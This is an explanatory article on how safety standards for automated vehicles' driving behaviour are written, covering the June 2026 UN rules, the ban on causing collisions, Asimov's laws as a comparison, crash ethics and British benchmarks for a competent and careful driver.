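# Writing safety standards for how automated vehicles behave towards people and each other

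## What a standard for driving behaviour is, and who writes it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. A safety standard for its behaviour sets out how the vehicle must drive around other people, including when it gives way, how much room it leaves a cyclist, and what it does when it cannot continue. Both these standards and the need for them are recent. According to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the private robotaxi fleets of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities. They share the streets with what regulators call other road users, meaning anyone using the road outside the automated vehicle, whether walking, cycling or driving.

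Makers design each ADS for particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which together make up its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, a society of engineers, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the system at most helps with steering and speed. At Level 3, the system drives in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the vehicle stays inside its ODD. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

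Vehicle regulations long predate automated driving, and they have mostly covered parts, such as brakes, lamps, seats and tyres, and the strength of the body in a crash. Regulators had good reason not to cover driving behaviour, because it depended on the driver, whom the state dealt with separately through the driving test, the traffic code and the courts. When a vehicle has no human driver, nobody takes the test or has a licence to lose. Behavioural requirements, which are rules about how the vehicle drives rather than how its parts are built, therefore have to replace licensing.

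The old rules for vehicle parts also need revising, since many of them presuppose a driver. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 81 federal standards to find out how they apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with an ADS, and asked for comments in its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). The UN's vehicle forum amended roughly 90 of its regulations in June 2026 so that they still apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This work is laborious but familiar, unlike the new task of writing down what good driving is.

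### From a goal to evidence

In November 2019 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, announced a focus group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving. IEEE Spectrum reported two goals from the group's planning document: that "AI remains aware, willing, and able to avoid collisions at all times", and that it match or exceed a competent, careful human driver. The group's chairman, Bryn Balcombe, wanted the resulting standards to work as a kind of Turing test for the road (in the original test, a machine passes if a person takes it for a human). His reason was that human drivers and driving software need to be able to predict each other.

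Neither goal is precise enough to test a vehicle against, though few people would object to either. "At all times" includes the moment when a lorry runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light. "Willing" is hard to define for a braking controller. The competent, careful driver is imaginary, so somebody has to specify that driver's reactions before anyone can compare a machine with them. The focus group itself planned 15 further deliverables, including specifications for evaluating AI drivers.

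It takes several steps to get from a goal to an authority's decision to pass or fail a vehicle. The drafter first turns the goal into a requirement, which states what the vehicle must do in given circumstances. The requirement then needs a measurable quantity and a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail. A test measures that quantity. Finally, someone has to judge how much the test results show about vehicles on the road, since the goal is about how they behave there.

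Every step is easy when the standard is for a brake. The goal is that a driver can stop the car in time, and the requirement is that full pressure on the pedal stops it within a short distance. The quantity is the stopping distance in metres from a set speed. If, for illustration, the threshold is 70 metres from 100 km/h, the car starts at 27.8 metres per second, and the average deceleration it needs is the square of that speed divided by twice the distance, or about 5.5 metres per second squared. The test needs a dry, level track and a measuring instrument. The results are good evidence because every car of the type leaves the factory with the same brakes. People can disagree about whether the threshold should be 70 or 65 metres while knowing exactly what the number means.

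When a pedestrian stands at the kerb and may or may not cross, the goal is to avoid hitting her and to let her go first where she has the right to. A requirement to give way to anyone "about to cross" would depend on her intentions, which no sensor measures. The drafter has to use things a camera can pick up instead, such as her distance from the kerb, her walking speed and the way she is facing. All of these mislead in ordinary cases. For example, people waiting for a bus stand close to the kerb and face the road.

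The threshold is harder still to set. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop, including 7 before it starts braking. If the rule lets it hold its speed until a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and she does so 15 metres ahead, it will still be doing about 32 km/h when it reaches her. From 30 km/h, it would stop in 9 metres. The rule could therefore make it slow to 30 km/h for everybody near the kerb, but it would then drive the whole length of a shopping street at that speed. Such caution can also cause crashes. IEEE Spectrum noted in 2019 that human drivers had run into the back of self-driving cars that stopped where most people would not have expected it. Whoever sets the threshold must decide how much delay, and how much risk of rear-end collisions, to accept for the sake of the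 few pedestrians who do step out, and measurements can inform that decision but not settle it.

Testing does not solve the drafter's problem either. Engineers can pull a dummy across a track and see whether the vehicle brakes for it, but the dummy follows a programme and gives few of the small cues drivers use to guess what a person will do. Twenty clean runs are good evidence of how the vehicle responds to dummies, but weaker evidence of how it will respond to a woman with a pram who has half turned away to talk to somebody. The maker may also change the software within a month of the test, and the results may then no longer apply.

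### Voluntary standards and binding rules

A voluntary standard is a document that companies may follow or ignore. Committees of engineers write it within a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), SAE International, the engineers' institute IEEE or the testing company UL. Several such efforts were already under way in 2019. IEEE Spectrum mentioned a UL standard for fully autonomous vehicles and a set of safety principles from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, whose members included carmakers, Uber, Lyft and SAE. BSI, the British standards body, was also writing its own standards.

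No law punishes a company merely for departing from ISO 26262, which covers dangerous faults in a car's electronics, or from ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Such standards gain force indirectly, when regulators build on them. After the UN vote of June 2026, the international associations of carmakers and of parts suppliers praised the new rules for being based on established international standards, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

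A regulation is law. The European Union has had rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and changed them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The wider venue is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). It belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but any UN member may take part. The forum meets three times a year, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), and specialist groups settle the technical text beforehand.

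What a regulation demands of a company in practice depends on who certifies the vehicle. Under type approval, the system in Europe and Japan, an authority examines a vehicle type and approves it before sale. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator steps in afterwards if they do not. An approval authority can read a long argument about how a vehicle behaves around pedestrians, ask questions and refuse approval. Under self-certification, no authority makes that judgement before sale, so the manufacturer needs a rule that gives the same result whoever runs the test. American law accordingly requires federal vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms, which is easy for a stopping distance but not for a requirement to give way to anyone about to cross.

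That may be part of why the United States has moved more slowly towards binding rules. It had no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. In July NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on behavioural competencies (the driving skills an ADS must show in its ODD), road works and following traffic laws in different jurisdictions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives July 2027 as the closing date for comments, which NHTSA may extend.

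### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 took a first step with UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without further input from the driver. On 24 June 2026, it adopted rules for automated driving in general. It voted twice on the same technical requirements because two treaties govern its work and the big car markets do not all belong to the same one. WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 agreement. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement.

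The 1958 Agreement is the stronger of the two. Countries that apply its regulations are bound by them and recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in any of those countries without a second examination. The Straits Times reported that more than half of the 62 parties took part in the June vote and agreed unanimously. Australia, although a party, issues no type approvals, as its representative reminded colleagues in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

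A global technical regulation is closer to a template. The forum adopts it by consensus and enters it in a registry. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each party is then expected to start the process of bringing all or part of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. Twelve parties voted for GTR No. 26: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. (The Straits Times reported 13 votes in favour, but the session report names twelve.) China's representative had already said in January that China's own regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

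The two instruments also take effect differently. GTR No. 26 has been in the registry since 24 June 2026 but does not bind carmakers until a country writes it into law. UN Regulation No. 185 was still a draft after the vote, according to the Secretary-General's notification of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. With 62 parties, that would take thirteen objections, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. If adopted, the regulation enters into force on 30 January 2027, when the six months end, except for parties that have objected or have chosen not to apply it yet. UN News and electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both gave a wait of about one month, which does not fit the treaty procedure. Under both instruments, national law still determines whether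 a vehicle with nobody at the wheel may use a public street.

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Its text consists of the draft that went to the June session and a list of late changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises those changes. Most fill in numbers and remove brackets, but a few affect data recording and the rules for what the vehicle does when it can no longer continue. Electrive described the rules as typically applying from Level 4 upwards. Inside Global Tech puts the lower limit at Level 3, which fits better with the text's many provisions on handing control back to a person.

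The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's standards, and that it drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The second of the 2019 goals is thus becoming law almost word for word. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. So governments have agreed on the goal and on many requirements, but have left much of the choice of quantities, thresholds and tests to the manufacturer, subject to review by an authority.

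This seems a reasonable decision, given how badly the pedestrian case fits a fixed threshold. But two authorities may be satisfied by different things, and under the 1958 Agreement the more lenient one's approval counts everywhere the regulation applies. A guidance document is meant to keep their interpretations consistent. It was still in draft when the forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows it going back to the responsible working party in September. That same month British officials listed requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. They asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it.

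An informal working group drafted both texts, with co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held 35 meetings over two years, 24 of them online. Two of its four secretaries came from carmakers' associations, one from SAE and one from a Japanese standards centre, so industry took part throughout. Others could also take part. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with animals and other non-human beings, proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. They noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and postponed the definition until their July meeting.

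The group now has three more years. Its new assignment, described in a request on GlobalAutoRegs, is expected to involve at least two rounds of amendments to both instruments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Japan wants the group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system acted as it did. British papers contain open questions about remote support and the mitigated risk condition, the UN name for the stable, usually stopped, state to which an ADS brings a vehicle that cannot continue. Amendments to No. 185 need a separate vote and a further six months for objections. If the last round follows the 2026 schedule, with a draft in January and a vote in June, its amendments will not take effect before about the start of 2030.

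## Asimov's laws of robotics and the simple goals of driving standards

IEEE Spectrum compared the driving goals of 2019 with the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. A European working group also appealed to "the principle that robots shall not cause injury to humans" in *WG2 conclusions/recommendations on road safety*, a draft on automated driving, and identified it in a footnote as Asimov's First Law. Traffic Technology Today reported that the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament suggested the laws as a general principle for designers and producers of robots. This is odd, because Asimov used the laws mainly as a source of plots, and in most of those plots the laws go wrong.

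### The laws in the stories

Asimov set out all three laws in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium, without which the heat will eventually kill them. They give the order casually, so it has little force. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect it. The selenium pool is dangerous for robots. The order pulls Speedy towards the pool with constant strength, while the danger pushes it back harder the closer it gets. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two cancel out. The laws as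 written rank obedience above self-preservation, but in the robot the strength of each varies, so a weak order can balance a serious danger. One of the engineers finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into lethal heat, which triggers the First Law.

In other stories the problem is the wording of the laws. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear, which hurts them more once they find out. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research station work near gamma radiation for periods too short to harm them. Robots keep dragging them out, because the First Law has no exception for small risks, so the station obtains robots without the clause about inaction. A psychologist points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. In *Robots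 and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that only people with a Solarian accent are human, which leaves the robots free to kill everyone else.

Roger Clarke, an information systems specialist, analysed such cases in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article of 1993–94. He found ambiguous terms, conflicts between and within the laws, and a heavy reliance on the robot's own judgement. He tried to fill the gaps with further laws, including a duty to carry out its programmed job and a ban on helping to build robots that are not subject to the laws. He still concluded that the stories refute the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain a robot. Fiction is limited evidence for that conclusion, because an author can always arrange for a rule to fail. A story can show that a set of rules has a gap, but not how often that gap would cause problems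 in practice.

Robin Murphy and David Woods made a different objection in *Beyond Asimov* (2009), which was that Asimov's laws place duties only on the robot, not on the people who deploy it. Their first alternative law therefore forbids people to deploy a robot unless they and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to people according to their roles. A robotaxi following this law would take directions about a closed road from a police officer but not from a passenger in a hurry. The third requires the robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

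### The laws beside the driving goals

The First Law's ban on injuring people corresponds to the goal of not causing collisions, but its ban on allowing harm through inaction has only a partial counterpart in driving standards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, quotes draft UN text under which an ADS that cannot avoid a collision must aim to reduce its severity. That duty covers only the vehicle's own crashes. The First Law would require a robot to drive into the path of a runaway lorry to save a cyclist, which no driving standard requires.

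Asimov's laws require robots to obey human orders, whereas the driving standards require vehicles to obey traffic law. The European working group wanted vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 to obey all relevant regulations, from speed limits to the rules for zebra crossings. This removes the problem of foolish orders from passengers, but traffic rules can conflict with each other, so they need their own ranking.

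The Third Law has no real counterpart. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the 2019 goals, like Asimov's laws, required obedience and self-protection as well as forbidding harm to people, but neither goal mentions obedience or self-protection. When a vehicle stops because it cannot continue, the stop is meant to protect its occupants and the people around it. A vehicle that wrecks an axle on the kerb to avoid hitting a child has behaved correctly.

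Asimov's laws have no equivalent to the goal of driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. That goal allows for some failures, because good drivers crash too. The UN document that contains it also includes the ban on causing collisions, which allows no failures.

### "Shall not cause collisions"

The ban is in paragraph 4.1.2.1 of the draft global regulation, which says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Earlier rules were narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, on lane-keeping systems, covers only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and approval guidelines from the European Commission had nearly the same qualification. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that, under the narrower ban, a tester must first establish which collisions count as foreseeable and preventable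 and then show that the ADS avoids them in every relevant scenario. This takes a great deal of work, but it produces a list of scenarios. The draft regulation omits the qualification, so whether an ADS complies depends on what it means to "cause" a collision.

It makes more sense to say that a vehicle causes a collision when it does something it should not have done and would otherwise have avoided the crash than to say that it causes any collision that would not have happened without it. Under the looser definition, a car waiting at a red light would cause the crash when a lorry hits it from behind. But the stricter definition depends on a standard of good driving, which has to come from somewhere else, such as traffic law or the imagined careful driver.

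Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose another car runs a red light, and an ADS with a green light sees the car in time to brake but carries on. Most people would blame the other driver first, but many would say the ADS helped cause the crash. Regulation No. 157 covers this case in a separate sentence, which requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

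The main American objection came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers. In a letter to NHTSA, it supported the global regulation as a whole but called this requirement unachievable because of blocked sensors, unpredictable behaviour by other people, force majeure, and the physics of stopping distances and reaction times. According to the Alliance, a footnote in the draft acknowledges that causation is complex to analyse, yet the ban remains absolute. The Alliance also argued that the clause does not properly separate the driving task from the hardware and software as a whole, and that American law requires objective, repeatable tests. It asked NHTSA to base any American version on unreasonable risk instead.

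Some of these examples are weaker than others. If a cyclist swerves into the side of a passing car, no sensible reading of "cause" makes the car responsible, so the ban does not demand the impossible. Stopping distances also excuse little, because a vehicle can calculate its own. If it takes a blind bend too fast to stop within the distance it can see, it has caused any collision that follows. The point about American law is stronger, since no finite series of tests can show that a vehicle never causes a collision. But "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure, so the Alliance's preferred wording would have the same problem.

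There is also a good reason to keep the ban. Manufacturers usually express risk as an average over many miles, so a company could tolerate a known fault that injures a few cyclists a year, on the grounds that its fleet prevents more injuries elsewhere. Under a flat ban, every collision the vehicle causes is a breach, however good the average. Breaches will certainly happen, so the ban is useful only if it specifies what the manufacturer must do about them.

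SAE proposed adding a requirement of this kind in May 2026, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS in its road testing or in confirmatory tests. If the ADS had played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after deployment would be handled through normal monitoring, which would take account of each country's law, so the same manoeuvre could count as causing a collision in one country but not in another.

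A second proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, concerned the events that manufacturers must report. The draft gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. The proposal was to delete it, because other people cause some collisions and no vehicle could avoid some others, such as hitting someone who suddenly appears in its path.

The ban seems not to have changed. GlobalAutoRegs summarised the late changes to UN Regulation No. 185, and a separate entry covers the changes to the global regulation. Neither summary mentions the collision clause or a definition of "cause", but both are brief and could omit a small change of wording.

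### A ball, a child and a motorcyclist

An ADS is driving at 50 km/h down a residential street when a ball rolls out from between parked cars 22 metres ahead. A motorcyclist is following 10 metres behind at the same speed. As in the earlier pedestrian example, the ADS takes half a second to respond and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The motorcyclist can brake just as hard but takes one second to react after the car starts braking.

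If the ADS brakes as hard as it can, the car stops after about 21 metres, just short of the ball, and the motorcycle runs into it at a relative speed of about 25 km/h. The hardest braking that leaves the motorcyclist room to stop is about 5.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car reaches the ball at about 20 km/h, and if a child has run after the ball, the car hits the child.

The First Law does not resolve this case, because it forbids the vehicle both to injure the motorcyclist by braking hard and to let the child come to harm by failing to brake hard enough. The sentence in Regulation No. 157 about avoiding a collision "without causing another one" does not resolve it either, because people can disagree about whether the ADS or the motorcyclist causes the crash behind.

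To get an answer, the engineers need to know how likely each crash is and how severe the injuries would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a child follows the ball into the road one time in ten, and that the motorcyclist reacts too slowly one time in two. Suppose also that a crash at these speeds seriously injures the child in 20% of cases and the motorcyclist in 10%. Hard braking then carries a 5% chance of serious injury (0.5 × 0.1), and softer braking a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2). Softer braking is better as long as the chance of a child following the ball is below 25%. If a camera detects what look like a child's legs behind the parked car, that chance rises well above 25% and the ADS should brake hard.

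This calculation treats the two people alike, but under traffic law a motorcyclist has a duty to leave enough room to stop, and nobody expects a small child to take the same care. Anyone who gives weight to that difference will want the car to brake hard at a lower probability than 25%. The right weight depends on what is fair, which cannot be determined from crash data.

### Ethical rules and unavoidable crashes

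German politicians tried to answer such questions early. Brown, in *Germany Outlines Three Laws of Robotics for Self-Driving Cars*, reported that the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had announced three rules for manufacturers, which Brown likened to Asimov's. One rule concerned property damage and personal injury. The English translation that Brown quoted gives property damage "precedence" over injury, which could be read as making property more important than people. Dobrindt presumably meant that a car should damage property rather than injure someone.

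The ethics commission appointed by his ministry, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules that were more careful in June 2017. It put protecting people above every other consideration of usefulness and held that approving automated vehicles is justified only if they do less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, the vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Programming that reduces the overall number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

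These rules settle some cases. If only a dog is chasing the ball, the car should spare the motorcyclist. The rules help less if a child is chasing it. The child is arguably uninvolved in a way the motorcyclist is not, but that reading stretches a rule written for other cases. The commission accepted that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, because too much depends on the situation. Germany nevertheless put part of the commission's advice into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the Act, an autonomous vehicle that cannot avoid doing harm must put the protection of human life first and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

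ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives manufacturers guidance on the ethical questions to consider when designing fully automated vehicles, but it does not prescribe which decisions the vehicle should make or how to program them. Two companies could follow it conscientiously and still build cars that brake differently for the ball. An authority could therefore use the standard to check whether a company has thought about the problem, but not to decide that the company's answer was wrong.

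The public debate has concentrated on starker cases derived from the trolley problem in philosophy, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues built an online game in which players decide whom a car with failed brakes will kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The German commission had already prohibited favouring the young, so the experiment showed at least that a regulator cannot simply adopt what most people choose.

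Many engineers think these dilemmas are a poor guide to writing standards, because a player knows exactly who will die, whereas an ADS can only estimate where people are and what they will do next. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, 2016) makes this point, and *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Noah Goodall, 2016) argues that everyday risk is the better subject.

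The dilemmas also begin too late, when driving more slowly beforehand could have prevented them. If the car in the ball example had been driving at 40 km/h, with the motorcycle still 10 metres behind, it could have stopped before the ball by braking at about 3.8 metres per second squared. The motorcyclist would have stopped with more than 6 metres to spare. A careful driver slows down beside parked cars on a residential street, especially when somebody is close behind, and a rule requiring this does more good than a rule about whom to hit. For the same reason, the German commission wanted designers to prevent critical situations from arising.

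Some trade-offs remain even when a car slows down. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan pointed out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that passes between a lorry and a cyclist can leave more room on one side only by leaving less on the other. It may make such passes thousands of times without hitting anyone, but over a large fleet the choice of position affects how many cyclists die. No single manoeuvre looks like a dilemma, so a regulator would need fleet statistics to notice the choice.

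### Where the parallel breaks down

Asimov's stories are good preparation for reading a draft standard. Readers learn to ask what the main words cover, as the UN experts have had to ask about animals and about "cause". The stories also show how two sensible rules can deadlock and how an absolute rule can lead to absurd caution. For example, a rule that puts preventing harm above everything else would, if taken literally, prohibit driving.

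The parallel is much weaker in who has to follow the rules. Speedy must resolve the conflict alone, on the spot, whereas engineers read Regulation No. 185 months before an ADS meets such a conflict on the road. They run the ball scenario in thousands of variations, choose how the vehicle should respond and defend the choice to an authority that can refuse approval. This is close to what Murphy and Woods wanted, because the duty falls on people who can explain themselves and be held responsible for their mistakes. The arrangement works less well for the single-model systems that Japan has raised, since their makers may be unable to identify where the software weighs the child's safety against the motorcyclist's.

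Vehicle rules also cover risk, which the First Law leaves out. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 rules require proof that a system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users, and both refer to residual risks in operation. Under a rule like that, the robots in "Little Lost Robot" could have left the people at the research station to their work. The new UN rules combine this idea with the flat ban on causing collisions, so someone will have to decide what happens when a vehicle that poses no unreasonable risk still causes a crash.

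Governments can correct a regulation, unlike the laws built into the brains of Asimov's robots. By early October 2026, four governments and the European Transport Safety Council had submitted a series of change requests, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, including one to clarify what "suitably engaged" means for a person about to take over the driving. A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October and can propose further amendments. The guidance document may come before any of these changes, since GlobalAutoRegs gives March 2027 for its possible adoption. It could explain what counts as causing a collision without anyone having to amend the clause.

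## How good a driver must the machine match?

The UN rules of June 2026 compare an ADS with a competent and careful human driver. Lawmakers could have chosen a different benchmark, and the choice matters because some people drive much more safely than others. A vehicle can be safer than the average driver and still crash several times as often as a good one.

The British government asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law in England, Wales and Scotland, to work out rules for automated vehicles. One of their consultation papers, *Automated Vehicles* (2020), set out the main benchmarks and the arguments for each.

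### The possible benchmarks

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to meet. If an ADS causes fewer casualties than human drivers do on average, engineers say it has a positive risk balance. A group of companies including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel adopted this principle in a 2019 white paper. They accepted that an ADS might do slightly worse than people in rare situations, as long as it did better overall.

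The best argument for a low bar is that waiting would lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years, the early start saved many more lives. But a regulator using the 10% threshold has to establish that a vehicle is 10% safer before approving it, and RAND has calculated that showing even a 20% lower death rate would take about 11 billion miles of driving.

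The average driver is also worse than most people imagine, because a small minority cause most of the casualties. Suppose that 90 drivers out of 100 each cause one crash in a given distance, and the other ten, who drink or speed, each cause 20. The average is 2.9 crashes per driver. An ADS that is 10% safer than that would cause 2.6, more than twice as many as nine out of ten drivers.

An average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Casualties could fall overall because people inside cars are safer, while pedestrians face more danger. The Law Commissions thought people would see this as unfair, since pedestrians never chose the risk and gain little from the vehicle. They recalled that the first airbags saved many lives but endangered small women, elderly people and children, because the designers had adult men in mind.

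A competent and careful driver is a much more demanding benchmark. The Law Commissions cited an American study that put 94% of serious crashes down to human error, and inferred that only 6% involved competent and careful drivers. That inference goes too far, because the study identified the last failure before each crash, which need not be the only cause, and a crash caused by a drunk driver may also involve someone who was driving well. Still, good drivers clearly cause few crashes.

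It is less clear whether an ADS has to match the good driver in every situation or only overall. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told the Law Commissions that "humans and robots will make different mistakes". An automated lane-keeping system might react faster than any person when the car in front brakes, but fail to recognise someone lying injured on a motorway. That failure disqualifies the system if it has to match the good driver in every situation, but if it only has to match overall, avoiding enough rear-end crashes could make up for running over the injured person.

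The third benchmark, a driver who causes no crash through their own fault, is slightly lower. It comes from the law of negligence, which makes drivers pay for harm they cause by failing to drive as a reasonable person would. Nobody would blame a driver for failing to swerve around a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, so an ADS that only braked would meet this benchmark, even if a skilled driver might have avoided the crash.

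Some companies have tried to turn this legal duty into formulas for safe speeds and distances, but courts also consider other factors. In *Jackson v Murray*, a Scottish case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015, a driver passed a stationary school minibus at 50 mph, below the limit of 60, and hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind it. The courts held him liable because he had not slowed down for the bus or kept a proper lookout. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, an appeal court 70% and the Supreme Court 50%. In another case, the court expected a driver to consider how strongly an ice cream van attracts children. An ADS can easily measure its distance from such a van, but it also needs to account for the risk that children near the van will step into the road.

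Other benchmarks don't involve a driver. British safety law usually requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A court explained in 1949 that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If this test applied to an ADS, and an extra sensor would prevent several deaths a year at a modest price, the manufacturer would have to fit it even if the vehicle already drove better than the best human. The test would be difficult to apply because inspectors usually judge what is practicable by established good practice, and there is little of that for automated driving.

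The main safety goal in the UN rules, the absence of unreasonable risk, also allows authorities to demand more than human performance. What counts as unreasonable depends on what society accepts, and people accept familiar risks they choose more readily than new ones imposed on them. An authority could therefore refuse to approve an ADS that drives as well as a careful person but fails in some strange and alarming way, though it would have to defend that judgement without a number to support it.

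### Britain's choice

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked consultees which of the three driver benchmarks was best, and none won a majority. Of the 89 responses counted in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who is not at fault. The other 38 proposed variations or something else.

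Some of the proposed variations were more precise than the options offered. Cycling UK wanted an ADS never to drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, suggested as the benchmark a competent human driving a car with the best available driver assistance, since many buyers would otherwise own such a car. Reimer proposed starting 5% to 10% above human performance and raising the requirement each year. Transport for London wanted vehicles to be safer than even a careful driver, in line with its aim to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the city's transport by 2041.

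The Law Commissions treated a positive risk balance as the minimum, because nobody argued that the economic benefits of automated vehicles would justify more injuries. They wanted the vehicles compared with British drivers, since some American states and EU countries have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths. They left ministers to decide whether to set a higher standard, because they thought that how much risk the public should accept is a political question, which experts can inform but not decide.

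They also gave a good reason for ministers to ask for more. When a drunk driver kills someone, the state prosecutes the driver and may send them to prison, so nobody regards the death as an acceptable result of having roads. If an ADS only has to beat the average, it could occasionally drive as badly as a drunk driver and still meet the standard, and its victims would be counted in the harm the standard allows.

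The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim covers harm that the first could miss, such as the added risk to passengers if an automated service draws them away from buses, which are much safer than cars.

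The Department for Transport called for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act sets the level of safety but gives no way to measure it, so the statement will have to supply most of the practical detail. The Law Commissions expected such a standard to be useful mainly once vehicles are in service. Before then, an authority can examine how an ADS handles many scenarios, but it cannot predict the number of injuries with any precision.

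### From the phrase to numbers

UN Regulation No. 157, on lane-keeping systems, shows how far drafters can go in defining a careful driver. Defining one was easier here than for the 2026 rules because UNECE originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

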